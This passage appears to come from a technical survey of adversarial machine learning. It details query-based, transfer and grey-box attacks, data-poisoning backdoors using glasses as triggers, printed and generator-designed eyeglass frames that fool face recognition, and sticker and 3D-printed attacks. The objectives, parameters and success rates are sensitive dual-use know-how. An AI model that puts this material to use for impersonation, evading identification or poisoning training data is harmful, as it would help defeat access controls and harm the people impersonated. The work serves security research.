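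The Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the system already gets wrong and moves it towards the original along the boundary, rejecting any step that restores the right answer. Lowd and Meek's spammer did much the same with emails in 2005. HopSkipJump, a later method, works in three stages, which *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises:

1. Find the boundary by binary search between the original and a misclassified picture. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance.
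2. Query random points near the boundary and use their labels to estimate which direction leads away from it.
3. Step in that direction, then search back towards the original to make the change smaller.

For impersonation, the starting picture would be a photograph of the person whom the attacker wants to pass as.

### Training a substitute

An attacker can use queries to train a substitute network whose gradient is available, instead of measuring the target's gradient. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this using only the labels the target returned. Their attacker collects a small set of suitable pictures, sends them to the target for labels, and trains the substitute on the results. The attacker then makes a copy of each picture, altered slightly in the direction that most affects the substitute's output, obtains labels for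 the copies and trains the substitute again. After several rounds, the attacker applies the gradient sign method to the substitute and sends the altered pictures to the target. The attack relies on transfer, meaning that pictures altered to mislead one model can also mislead another.

The set doubles in every round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds, with a query for each. To save queries, the researchers also tried copying only a random selection of the pictures in later rounds. They tested the attack on classifiers that they had trained through the Amazon and Google cloud services to read handwritten digits. The percentages are shares of 10,000 altered test images that the service misclassified:

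| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with the saving | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Logistic regression, a simple linear method, did especially well against Amazon with few queries, probably because Amazon's own classifier used it too. A third service, MetaMind, misclassified 78.72% of the images in a run that used 6,400 queries and started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Another run started from 150 digits and reached 84.24%. By the same doubling, that run would need 9,600 queries, though the 84.24% figure often appears next to 6,400.

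The substitute did not have to be a good classifier. The two used against MetaMind classified only 81% and 67% of ordinary test digits correctly. The substitute's design mattered more than the researchers' phrase "limited impact" suggests. In one comparison of nine designs against the researchers' own network, the misclassification rate ranged from 43% to 76%, and removing the layers designed for images lowered it most.

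These experiments are good evidence that keeping a model secret does not protect it, but they tested an easy goal. Any wrong digit counted as a success, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of the full range. As the changes grew stronger, MetaMind labelled most of the images as 4 or 8, whatever the original digit. Such errors could be enough for an attacker who only wants to go unrecognised, but not for one trying to pass as a particular colleague.

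Papernot and colleagues used only the labels from their queries and discarded the probabilities that Amazon returned. The NIST taxonomy describes these queries as score-based, which understates the result.

### No queries at all

An attacker who cannot query the system can still train a substitute on their own pictures and hope that images that fool the substitute also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured this transfer between six classifiers of handwritten digits by feeding the adversarial examples for each one to the others, which misclassified between 2% and 87.1% of them. The highest rate came from two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting. Between two neural networks of similar design, the rate was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other.

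These are low estimates, because each example contained the smallest change that would fool the classifier it was made for. Larger changes transfer better. Papernot and colleagues used their earlier attack, which changes a few pixels strongly, and raised the share of altered pixels from about 7% to 29%. Average transfer rose from 14.70% to 55.53%. Attackers have little room to enlarge changes to an image file if the changes must stay invisible, but they can make a printed pattern as conspicuous as the wearer will accept.

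Attacks seem to transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. An attacker can therefore design a pattern to fool several networks at once, hoping it will also fool the target. Without queries, the attacker cannot test the pattern on the target before standing in front of the camera.

### Grey-box access

Many realistic attackers have only partial knowledge of a system. They may know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the training data. Biggio and colleagues tested an early case, which they called "limited knowledge". Their attacker knew which features the PDF filter counted and what type of classifier it used, but had neither the trained classifier nor its training data. The attacker trained a copy on 100 files, a fifth as many as the real filter had used, and evaded the filter almost as often as with full knowledge.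 The researchers labelled those files by querying the filter, but the files' true labels worked about as well, so the attacker hardly needed the queries.

Developers of face recognition systems often start from a published network and train only the last stage on their own users, as Sharif and colleagues did. An attacker who guesses which network the developers used can download all of the parameters except those in the last stage.

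### How many queries attacks need now

According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, though the number varies greatly with the image and the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) tested Square Attack, an efficient method that uses scores, on Inception-v3, another standard image network. Square Attack needed 2,779 queries on average for the hardest 5% of images. The paper's new method needed far fewer queries on these images, but more than Square Attack on the average image.

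Attacks that use only a model's predicted labels have also improved. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) succeeded on substantially more images than earlier methods, with the largest advantage when few queries were allowed. Average query counts can be misleading because researchers calculate them only over the images where an attack succeeds. A better attack can have a higher average because it also succeeds on difficult images where others fail.

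Some queries can also be riskier for the attacker than others. A refused attempt at a door, for example, may attract a guard, unlike an accepted one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapted label-only attacks to such cases by steering them towards the less risky kind of query, with improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

All these figures come from altering image files. Sending a thousand queries to an online service may take minutes and cost little, but a device that asks for a PIN after five failed tries makes that many queries impossible. If each query also required printing a new pair of glasses, even a hundred would be burdensome. An attacker who needs a physical object would do better to run the search on an online version of the product, or on a substitute model, and print only the result.

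### The case for assuming full knowledge

Researchers often test systems against a white-box attacker so that the result does not depend on keeping a secret. A departing contractor may take the parameters, a developer may have built the system on a public network, and an attacker who can query the system may train a substitute. A system that withstands the best attack from someone with full knowledge should also withstand attackers who know less. Vassilev and colleagues give this worst case as the main reason for assuming so much knowledge.

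The argument against planning for the worst case is that it does not show how likely an attack is. An operator could spend heavily on stopping an attacker who does not exist, and some researchers hold that real attackers do not compute gradients. Vassilev and colleagues themselves call black-box attacks the most practical kind.

A white-box test gives the worst case only if the tester uses their knowledge of the model well. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network to resist small changes to images, then attacked it with larger ones. The gradient sign method fooled the network on 43.29% of images when they computed the changes from its own gradient, and on 71.25% when they used a substitute network's gradient. The training had made the network's gradient a poor guide to which changes would fool it, but had not removed the weakness, so the simple white-box test underestimated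 the risk.

### Glasses as a planted trigger

All the methods so far do not alter the trained system. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, instead used glasses to influence what the system learns. Their attacker knows nothing about the model or the existing training data, but can add some photographs to the training set, as a member of the data collection team could. The photographs show various people wearing one particular pair of glasses, all labelled with the name of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. A network trained on them associates the glasses with that name, so anyone who later wears the same pair can pass as that person.

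| | Glasses of Sharif and colleagues | Glasses of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Evasion | Poisoning, then use of the trigger |
| What the attacker needs | The network's parameters | A way to add labelled training photographs |
| The object | A pattern computed for one wearer | An ordinary pair from a shop |
| Who can use it | The wearer it was computed for | Anyone who knows which pair to wear |

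Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a network trained to recognise 1,283 people from about 600,000 images. They pasted a picture of glasses onto 57 face photographs, about one in every 10,000 training images. The network then gave the attacker's chosen name to about 90% of faces with the same glasses pasted on, counting only answers with a probability above 0.85. Other glasses never triggered the attack. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning, so a routine accuracy test would not have exposed the attack. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced the sunglasses attack, which succeeded on 100% of images with the trigger while the network remained 97.8% accurate on clean ones.

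A reviewer of the training data might notice 57 people wearing identical purple sunglasses and labeled with the same name. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which they blended the glasses into the training photographs at 20% strength, which made them hard to see, and used them at full strength only in the attack. With purple sunglasses, 57 photographs were still enough for a success rate above 90%. With large black-framed glasses, which cover less of the face, 57 photographs produced a success rate of only 7.25%, and the attacker needed 577 to pass 90%.

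They also tested a simpler attack, in which the attacker adds images of their own face to the training data under somebody else's name. Five slightly altered copies of a single photograph were enough for a 100% success rate in all ten trials. However, the test images were also copies of that photograph, with faint noise added, so this is a much easier test than recognising the same person on another day.

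Real glasses gave mixed results. The researchers photographed five friends from five angles, once in a pair of sunglasses and once in a pair of reading glasses. Pasted images alone did not plant the trigger, so for each person tested, the training set also had to include real photographs of the other four wearing the glasses. With 40 poisoned samples, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two of the friends, but 200 samples did not achieve this for the other three. With 80 samples, the reading glasses worked in at least one of the five photographs of each person, a rate of at least 20%.

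An attacker who wants a reliable physical trigger may need more than access to training images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used sunglasses, stickers, a bandana and earrings as triggers. Under its threat model, the attacker doesn't need to know the network's parameters or architecture, but must be able to obtain photographs of people from the training set wearing the chosen object.

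## Printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition, 2016 to 2019

Sharif and colleagues misled face recognition networks with frames printed on an ordinary inkjet printer, a year before the poisoning attack that used shop-bought sunglasses. The sunglasses worked only because someone had tampered with the training data, which the printed frames did not require. Sharif and colleagues counted impersonation as a success only when the network classified the wearer as the chosen target, and dodging as a success whenever it classified her as anyone but herself. Their attacker has full knowledge of the network but can change only her own appearance.

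The attacker also has to avoid notice. People had already fooled face recognition with 3D-printed masks and with photographs taken from social networks, but these are conspicuous, and a check for a live face stops most of them. Glasses are ordinary, and if the system misidentifies the wearer, she can blame the software.

The researchers attacked three networks. The largest, built by another group, recognised 2,622 celebrities, none of whom was available to test the glasses. A dodging test needs a wearer whom the network was trained to recognise, because it misidentifies anyone else even without the glasses. The researchers therefore trained two more networks on themselves and others, one to recognise ten people and one to recognise 143. These networks correctly identified 97.43% and 96.75% of ordinary test photographs, respectively.

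### Changes too small to print

The first experiments altered image files. When the attack could change any pixel of the face, it succeeded in every attempt at dodging and impersonation on the largest network. It changed each pixel by an average of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255.

No printer can reproduce changes that small. When the researchers printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the size of the change. Even if the attacker could apply the pattern to her skin, the printer's errors would obscure it.

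Spectacle frames avoid the problem because a frame can have any colour without looking like an attack, so the changes can be far larger than the printing error. However, frames cover only a small part of the face. The thick ones that Sharif and colleagues chose cover about 6.5% of the aligned face image, or roughly 3,300 of its 50,176 pixels. In image files, every dodging attempt succeeded on all three networks, as did every impersonation on the two smaller ones. On the largest network, 91.67% of impersonations succeeded. The researchers suspected that this rate was lower because the network has 2,622 names to choose from, so the regions belonging to other people often lie between the wearer and the target. In *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) credit these frames with setting the pattern for physical attacks on face recognition, and say that later attacks moved to larger patches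 and stickers because frames cover so little area.

### Building the objective

To design frames for a real face, the program has to find a pattern r that misleads the network in many photographs, has few sharp edges and uses colours that the printer can produce. For impersonating a target t, Sharif and colleagues wrote this as one sum:

minimise Σ L(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r), where the first sum runs over all photographs x in a set X

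The first term is the classification loss. A pattern computed for one photograph may fail on the next if the wearer turns her head slightly, so X contains a session of photographs of her without the glasses. The program draws the same frames onto each photograph and adds up the losses. At every step it shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern still works if the glasses slip down her nose. For dodging, the program instead raises the loss on the wearer's own name.

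The second term, total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σ √((r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})²)

Here r_{i,j} is the pixel in row i and column j. In a row with brightness values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the differences between neighbouring pixels add up to 0.3. If the row alternates between 0.2 and 0.5 instead, they add up to 0.9. A camera is unlikely to capture the alternating row accurately, and a smooth pattern also looks more like something a person would buy.

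The third term is the non-printability score. To find out what their printer could do, the researchers printed a palette that spanned a fifth of all colours, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 resulting colours to a representative set P of 30. The score of a pixel with colour c multiplies its distances to all of them:

NPS(c) = ∏ |c − p|, over all p in P

The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. A pixel that exactly matches one of the 30 colours scores zero, because one factor in its product is zero.

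Later work often uses a different formula under the same name. The 2022 survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* attributes to Sharif and colleagues a score that uses only the squared distance to the nearest printable colour. The two formulas can rank pixels differently. Suppose a printer can produce only three shades of grey, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A pixel at 0.4 has distances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, whose product is 0.03. A pixel at 0.75 has distances of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.15, whose product is about 0.054. The pixel at 0.4 scores better under the product formula, although the one at 0.75 is closer to a printable shade.

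Even a printable colour may come out wrong, so the researchers also recorded which colour the printer produced for each colour requested. Before printing the frames, they replaced each colour in the design with the one whose printed result came closest to it.

Limiting a pattern's colours doesn't always weaken it on screen. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) compared patterns for misleading models that analyse aerial images. In simulation, patterns restricted to a printer's measured colours did clearly better than unrestricted ones on three of six models that label regions of an image. The restriction reduced success on other kinds of model, and the reason for the difference is unknown.

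Sharif and colleagues set κ₁ to 0.15 and κ₂ to 0.25. They could not try many other values because each step took about 53 seconds on a laptop, and one pair of glasses could take up to 300 steps, or nearly four and a half hours.

### Three wearers in a windowless room

Three of the researchers, Lujo Bauer, Sruti Bhagavatula and Mahmood Sharif, wore the printed frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera and kept a neutral expression. The program randomly picked the people they would impersonate. The percentages are shares of the images from each session. The last column includes only images in which the target's probability exceeded the threshold, which was 0.85 for the system that recognized ten people and 0.90 for the one that recognized 143.

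| People enrolled | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Sharif | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

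Dodging was reliable. On the larger network, the average probability assigned to the wearer's correct identity fell to 0.03 or less for all three wearers. Success at impersonation depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target. Bauer, a white man of 41, passed as a 40-year-old actress in most images, while Bhagavatula, a South Asian woman of 24, rarely passed as the 79-year-old Powell, and Sharif, a man of 24, rarely passed as Owen, another man. Since Sharif and Owen are both men, a difference in sex does not explain the failures. Age may have played a part, because the two pairings that mostly failed had the widest age gaps, 55 and 27 years, compared with at most 21 years in the other four. Six pairings are too few to settle this, and the researchers suggested only that some targets are harder for some wearers to impersonate.

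The threshold accepted impersonations to which the network assigned a high probability and rejected those that only narrowly beat the other names. Jovovich's average probability in Bauer's images was 0.78, below the threshold of 0.85, and about half of his successes were rejected. Malkovich's was 0.99, and the threshold made no difference. A strict threshold therefore stops weak impersonations, but two of the six pairings passed in every image.

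On the ten-person network, Sharif did not dodge recognition in any image with the standard frames. He was the only person in that network's training set who wore glasses, and the researchers guessed that the network had learned to treat glasses as a sign of him, so that a small change to the frames could not outweigh their presence. Larger frames, which covered 10% of the image, raised his dodging rate from zero to 80% but looked odder. He also needed larger frames to impersonate Owen. The summary that three people dodged in at least 80% of images is therefore true only if the attacker may change glasses after a failure.

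### A search through Face++

The attack with printed glasses required a copy of the network. Sharif and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service that let customers upload labelled photographs and then identified faces in new ones. They enrolled the same ten people. For each query, the service returned only the three most likely names and their confidence scores.

Dodging turned out to need no search, as randomly coloured glasses worked at once on several images. For impersonation, the researchers used particle swarm optimisation, which borrows its idea from the movement of flocks of birds. The program starts with 25 random pairs of glasses and scores each one by querying the service. It then changes every pair, moving it partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best version that any of the 25 has reached, with some randomness. The score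 to minimise was

rank of the target × (highest confidence ÷ target's confidence)

If the target ranks third with a confidence of 20 and the top-ranked name has a confidence of 60, the score is 3 × 60 ÷ 20 = 9. The search ends when the target ranks first, which gives a score of 1.

This score is useless when the target is not among the three names, because every pair of glasses then gets the same bad score. The program therefore starts by trying to impersonate the person with the second most likely name, since glasses that resemble that person may bring new names into the top three. If the real target appears among them, the program switches to it. Otherwise it tries another of the new names.

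The researchers tested four combinations of source and target, two chosen at random and two in which the target was not among the three names for the original photograph. Each combination succeeded in all three runs, after an average of 25, 59, 109 and 134 queries. Face++ allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so its limit did not prevent the attack. The lowest average, 25, equals the size of the starting batch, which suggests that in one combination a random pair of glasses already worked. This is less surprising with only ten names to choose from than it would be with a database of thousands.

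The test against commercial software used only digital images. The glasses were never printed or shown to a camera, and the search did not optimize the pattern to work in more than one photograph. Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition* obscured this distinction by reporting that the frames could make commercial-grade software identify the wrong person with up to 100% success. The paper reports 100% success rates for both printed glasses and commercial software, but they come from separate experiments.

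### Hiding from the face detector

A person who wants privacy may prefer not to be identified at all, since a wrong name can put the blame on somebody else. A wrong name can also attract attention, for instance at an airport that compares faces with a list of expected passengers. Sharif and colleagues therefore also attacked the Viola-Jones face detector. Earlier attempts to hide faces had used heavy make-up or light-emitting glasses, which are conspicuous.

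Gradient methods don't work directly on this detector. Each classifier in its chain adds up the outputs of many simple tests, and each test gives one of two fixed values depending on whether some feature of the picture exceeds a cut-off. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves every output the same, so the gradient is zero. The researchers replaced each abrupt switch with a smooth S-shaped curve, which has a nonzero gradient, and searched for the smallest change to the picture that brought the total below the level needed to pass the first classifier.

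They tried this on 20 frontal photographs of celebrities and hid 19 of the faces from detection. The changes were large enough to see, averaging about 16 per pixel across the three colour channels combined. They then added accessories to the pictures before running the attack: glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, a winter hat, and the black grease that athletes wear under their eyes. All 20 faces then escaped detection, and the changes made on top of the accessories averaged about 3 per pixel.

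These tests, too, used only image files. Someone could wear a real wig and hat, but the remaining changes to the skin are about as faint as those the researchers had judged impractical to print on a face. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one old detector was weak than that a person could wear such a disguise.

### A network that designs glasses

The 2016 method had no good way to make glasses look normal. Smoothness helps, but many smooth patterns would still look strange on glasses, and nobody has a formula for what looks normal. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) used examples of normal-looking glasses instead. An earlier version, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), described the same approach.

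The researchers collected 26,520 images from the web by searching for glasses of various colours, styles and brands, then used a classifier to select 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background. Software transferred the colours and texture of each pair onto one fixed frame shape, twice with slightly different results, producing 16,680 training images. The researchers also changed every colour to the nearest one their printer could produce, so that a model trained on the images would learn to use printable colours.

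The design rests on a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list z of 25 random numbers into a picture of frames. The discriminator D receives real and generated frames and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate that a picture is real. Training raises

Σ log D(real frames) + Σ log(1 − D(G(z)))

by adjusting D, and lowers the second sum by adjusting G. As D improves at spotting generated frames, G has to produce more convincing ones.

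Sharif and colleagues added the face recognition network as a third network, with fixed parameters. For impersonation, training also adjusts G to raise the target's probability minus the sum of all the others. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this equals 2p_t − 1, where p_t is the target's probability. It ranges from −1, when p_t is 0, to +1, when p_t is 1. For dodging, training adjusts G to raise 1 − 2p_y, where p_y is the probability of the wearer's real identity.

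Each update to G combines two directions of change, one that makes the frames more realistic and one that makes the recognition system more likely to give the wrong name. The researchers scale both to the same length, then weight realism at 0.25 and deception at 0.75. Training stops when the glasses achieve the attacker's goal or after one pass through the examples, whichever comes first, because longer training produced frames that stood out.

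This method can produce many different designs, while the 2016 method produced one pattern per run. For the physical tests, the researchers generated 48 pairs of glasses for each attack, tested them on screen and printed the best.

### What the generator gained

The same three researchers wore the new glasses to attack four networks. Two used the 2016 architecture, and two used OpenFace, a much smaller one designed for mobile devices. One network of each type was trained to recognize ten people and the other 143. This time the wearers moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle on video, and the researchers classified every third frame, about 75 per attack. They repeated the tests with the 2016 method. The percentages below are shares of video frames, averaged over the four networks.

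| Wearer | Dodging, 2016 method | Dodging, generator | Impersonation, 2016 method | Impersonation, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 9% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Bauer | 96% | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| Bhagavatula | 95% | 99% | 43% | 64% |
| All three | 67% | 97% | 31% | 68% |

Sharif and colleagues emphasise the averages in the last row, and in places give the final figure as 70%, but nearly all of the gain in dodging comes from Sharif himself. The old method failed completely for him on three of the four networks, while for Bauer and Bhagavatula it already worked in about 95% of frames. This weakens the 2016 explanation that Sharif was hard to disguise because only he had worn glasses in training. The researchers had since added glasses to everyone's training photographs, and the old method still failed only for him.

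The gain in impersonation is broader, although it shrinks from 37 percentage points to about 21 without Sharif. The figures also depend on a generous rule that let wearers try another random target when an impersonation failed, usually because the generated colours were too extreme to print. The three wearers went through 22 targets to obtain the 12 results in the average, and one of those 12 worked in only 3% of video frames. Allowing retries makes sense for an intruder who can pass as any enrolled person, but it overstates the chances of someone who must impersonate a particular person, such as the director.

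Applying a threshold again lowered the success rate. On average, only about 37% of video frames gave the target a probability above the level each network needed to keep out strangers, and four of the 12 impersonations never reached that level.

### Head angle and lamplight

Head position varied between images and colour varied between pairs of glasses, so the researchers could estimate how each affected the attack's success. On the two networks with the 2016 architecture, every degree that the wearer turned or tilted away from the camera multiplied the odds of success by about 0.94. At ten degrees, the odds were roughly half of what they were face-on. On the OpenFace networks, tilting the head up or down made success more likely. Colour affected success on all four networks. Going from the most to the least printable glasses in the experiment cut the odds of success to about a third, which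 supports the emphasis on printing in both papers.

In a separate test, the researchers lit the wearer from one side with a lamp and a dimmer, at five levels ranging from a dim corridor to a brightly lit shop. Dodging succeeded in 96% of video frames on average and impersonation in 61%. The researchers had measured how the printed colours changed with the light and built those changes into the training. Without that step, Sharif's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%, though with a single wearer the drop was only marginally significant.

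The lamp test is less demanding than it sounds, because the generator had trained on photographs taken at the same five light levels and the wearers kept their heads still. An attacker could prepare in the same way for an entrance where they can take photographs beforehand, but not for an unfamiliar camera on a street. Neither paper tested the glasses in daylight or at varying distances.

### Whether people notice

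In 2016 the researchers had only argued that their glasses would pass as normal. For the later paper they asked 301 people in the United States to look at pictures of 30 pairs and say which were real designs and which an algorithm had generated. Half of the pairs were attacks, and all 30 differed only in colour and texture.

| Glasses | Share that participants marked as real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
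| Generator, made for image files | 49% |
| Generator, made for printing | 45% |
| 2016 method, made for image files | 31% |
| 2016 method, made for printing | 34% |

Participants judged even the real designs to be real only 61% of the time, so 61% is a more useful benchmark than 100%. By that measure, the generator closed about half of the gap that the old method had left. An attacker can also choose a more convincing pair than average. Participants judged the best 14% of the printable designs to be real at least 60% of the time, which matches the better half of the real designs.

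Sharif and colleagues trained a detector to recognise attack images, then trained the generator to fool both the detector and the face recognition network. Dodging still succeeded every time in image files, but the glasses looked less realistic, and participants marked only 43% of them as real.

The study measured whether a texture looks like a commercial design. Participants saw flat pictures of frames, with no face behind them, and knew that some were artificial. A receptionist would see paper stuck to a plastic frame on a person's face, which makes detection easier than in the study, but would have no reason to look for an artificial design, which makes it harder. The study's percentages therefore don't show how often a receptionist would notice the glasses.

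### One design for many wearers

Each pair described so far was made for one person, using dozens of that person's photographs. A design that worked for anyone could be sold. Sharif and colleagues tested whether such a design was possible by training the generator on photographs of many people at once. When they included large numbers of people, the frames began to look bizarre, so they sorted people into groups of ten with similar faces and trained a separate generator for each group.

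After training on 100 people, a set of ten designs let 92% of the people not used in training dodge recognition on one network built to recognize 143 people, and 94% on the other. Five designs from a generator trained on five people worked for more than half. A person counted as hidden if at least one design in the set worked, so a buyer would still have to find out which pair to wear.

These numbers overstate how well the glasses would work for a customer, for three reasons. The researchers generated 100 pairs, chose the ten that together fooled the network on the most test images, and scored them on those same images. They tested only one image of each person. They also did not print the designs. Participants in the user study marked 38% of the designs as real, compared with 52% of those made for one person to evade recognition.

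A seller would also need the glasses to work on networks that the designer had never seen. The researchers tested this using video of the printed glasses made for individual wearers. Of the video frames that dodged a network with the 2016 architecture, 44% to 52% also dodged the OpenFace network trained to recognize the same number of people. Only 20% to 28% of those that dodged an OpenFace network also dodged its 2016 counterpart. Some of the success on OpenFace reflects the weakness of those networks, which misidentified wearers in 14% to 22% of images even when the glasses were generated with no intent to deceive. The paper reports no such test for impersonation.

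### Ten names or thousands

Both papers tested small sets of enrolled people, and the size of the set seems to affect impersonation. In the 2019 results, glasses passed the threshold in an average of 57% of video frames on the ten-person networks and about 18% on the 143-person networks. With more people enrolled, the target's score has to exceed more alternatives. The 2016 results went the other way, with two perfect impersonations on the larger network and none on the smaller, but three wearers are too few to settle the question. No one wore printed glasses in front of the network that recognised 2,622 people.

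Dodging may be easier when more people are enrolled, because there are more wrong names the network could output. The networks in these tests had also trained on about 40 photographs of each wearer. A watch list may hold only one old picture of a suspect, which makes dodging easier because the system is less likely to recognize the suspect in the first place.

The networks tested with printed glasses all assigned each face a name from a fixed list, so to impersonate someone, the wearer had to make the target's name outscore nine or 142 others. In a system that compares embeddings, the wearer's face must also be close enough to the target's stored reference to count as a match.

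## Stickers on objects and road signs, 2016 to 2026

The people who tested printed glasses stood near a camera and faced it. In a moving car's camera image, a road sign starts as a small patch of pixels, and seconds later the car passes it at an angle. From 2016, researchers tried to make printed patterns that would still work as distance, angle and light changed, first on sheets of paper and then on toys, road signs and stickers. They soon disagreed about whether any of these would mislead a real car.

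### Photographs of printouts

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used ordinary attacks to alter image files, then printed and photographed the results. They did nothing to help the alterations survive printing. Their attacker knows everything about the target, the Inception-v3 network, but can only reach it by putting a printed image in front of a camera. Each pixel could change by at most 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which looks like faint noise.

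The researchers compared the fast gradient sign method with two attacks that take many small steps. One of these pushes the picture away from its correct class, and the other pushes it towards the class the network considers least likely, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. They printed sheets of clean and altered pictures on an office printer, with a QR code in each corner, and photographed them indoors with a handheld phone, roughly straight on. Software then used the codes to straighten each photo and cut out the pictures. The table shows the share of about 100 pictures per attack that the network classified correctly.

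| Attack | Altered file | Photo of altered print | Photo of clean print |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps, away from the correct class | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that worked best on digital files was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Many small steps produce a fine pattern that depends on exact pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. Kurakin and colleagues measured this loss with a destruction rate, the share of altered images that fool the network as files but are classified correctly after printing and photographing. The rate was 12.5% for the single-step attack and 72.2% for the many-step attack that aimed at the least likely class. In separate tests on files, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90%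 of the many-step attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast undid less than a fifth of attacks of any type.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker using the single-step method could expect about two-thirds of the printed images to be misclassified. The network also misclassified a fifth of the clean printouts, so the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points of that. An attacker who can choose the picture does better. When the researchers used only pictures on which the single-step attack had already worked with high confidence, the network classified 5.1% of the photographed prints correctly.

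In a later repetition of the experiment, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), printing destroyed the patterns made by purely digital methods, and the network classified the pictures correctly. The researchers then computed the loss from the network's outputs for images that had been printed and photographed. In many cases, the resulting patterns reduced accuracy to zero when printed, although they worked poorly as digital files. Changes too faint for a person to notice can therefore survive printing, but the attacker may have to design them for the printer and camera.

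### Averaging over viewpoints

Kurakin's phone always looked straight at the page. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with a moving camera by putting the movement into the calculation. They called the method expectation over transformation. In the notation used for the earlier attacks, it solves

minimise E [ L(f(g(x + r)), t) + λ · d(g(x + r), g(x)) ], averaged over views g drawn from a range G

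Here g is one view of the object, with a particular angle, distance and brightness, and G is the range of views the attacker wants to cover. E stands for the average. The first term is the loss on the target class t. The second penalises d, the difference the camera would see between the altered object and the original.

Suppose one pattern gives the target a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.05 from the side, while another gives it 0.60 from both. The average loss is about 1.50 for the first and 0.51 for the second, so the program selects the pattern that works moderately well from both angles.

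For a solid object, the attacker changes the colours on its surface and leaves the shape alone. The program repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of random views. Athalye and colleagues used 40 at a time, and kept up to 80% of them for the next round to save computing time.
2. Render the object in its current colours from each view.
3. Compute the loss for each picture and take the average.
4. Calculate how each point on the surface affects that average, and change the colours slightly in the direction that lowers it.

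The fourth step is possible because each pixel of a rendered picture is a weighted sum of points on the surface, plus a constant. The gradient can pass back through that sum to the surface as easily as through a layer of the network.

The researchers 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in altered colours and photographed each 100 times from many sides. They had picked the target classes at random, rifle for the turtle and espresso for the baseball. Inception-v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16 and as a turtle in 2. The other wrong objects were often related to rifles, such as a revolver or a holster. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs, as another wrong object in 31 and as a baseball in 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

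This attacker still has white-box access, as Kurakin's did, but must now make one object produce one chosen wrong answer from any side. The method has no guarantee of working for views outside G. For the turtle, G covered every rotation and a fourfold range of brightness, but the farthest camera position was only 20% farther away than the nearest. By comparison, a car that drives from 40 feet to 5 feet from a sign starts eight times farther away than it ends.

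### Stickers that pass for vandalism

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, chose road signs because an attacker may have no access to a car's computer but can easily walk up to a sign. The attacker controls only the sign's surface, since the background changes as the car moves. They wrote this limit into the formula as a mask:

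minimise λ‖M · r‖ + NPS(M · r) + average of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · r)), t) over photographs xᵢ

The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros that allows changes only where it contains a one. Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign's position in photograph i, and NPS is the non-printability score from the glasses experiment. To choose where to put the stickers, the researchers first computed changes to the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then set the mask to one in those places and computed the pattern again.

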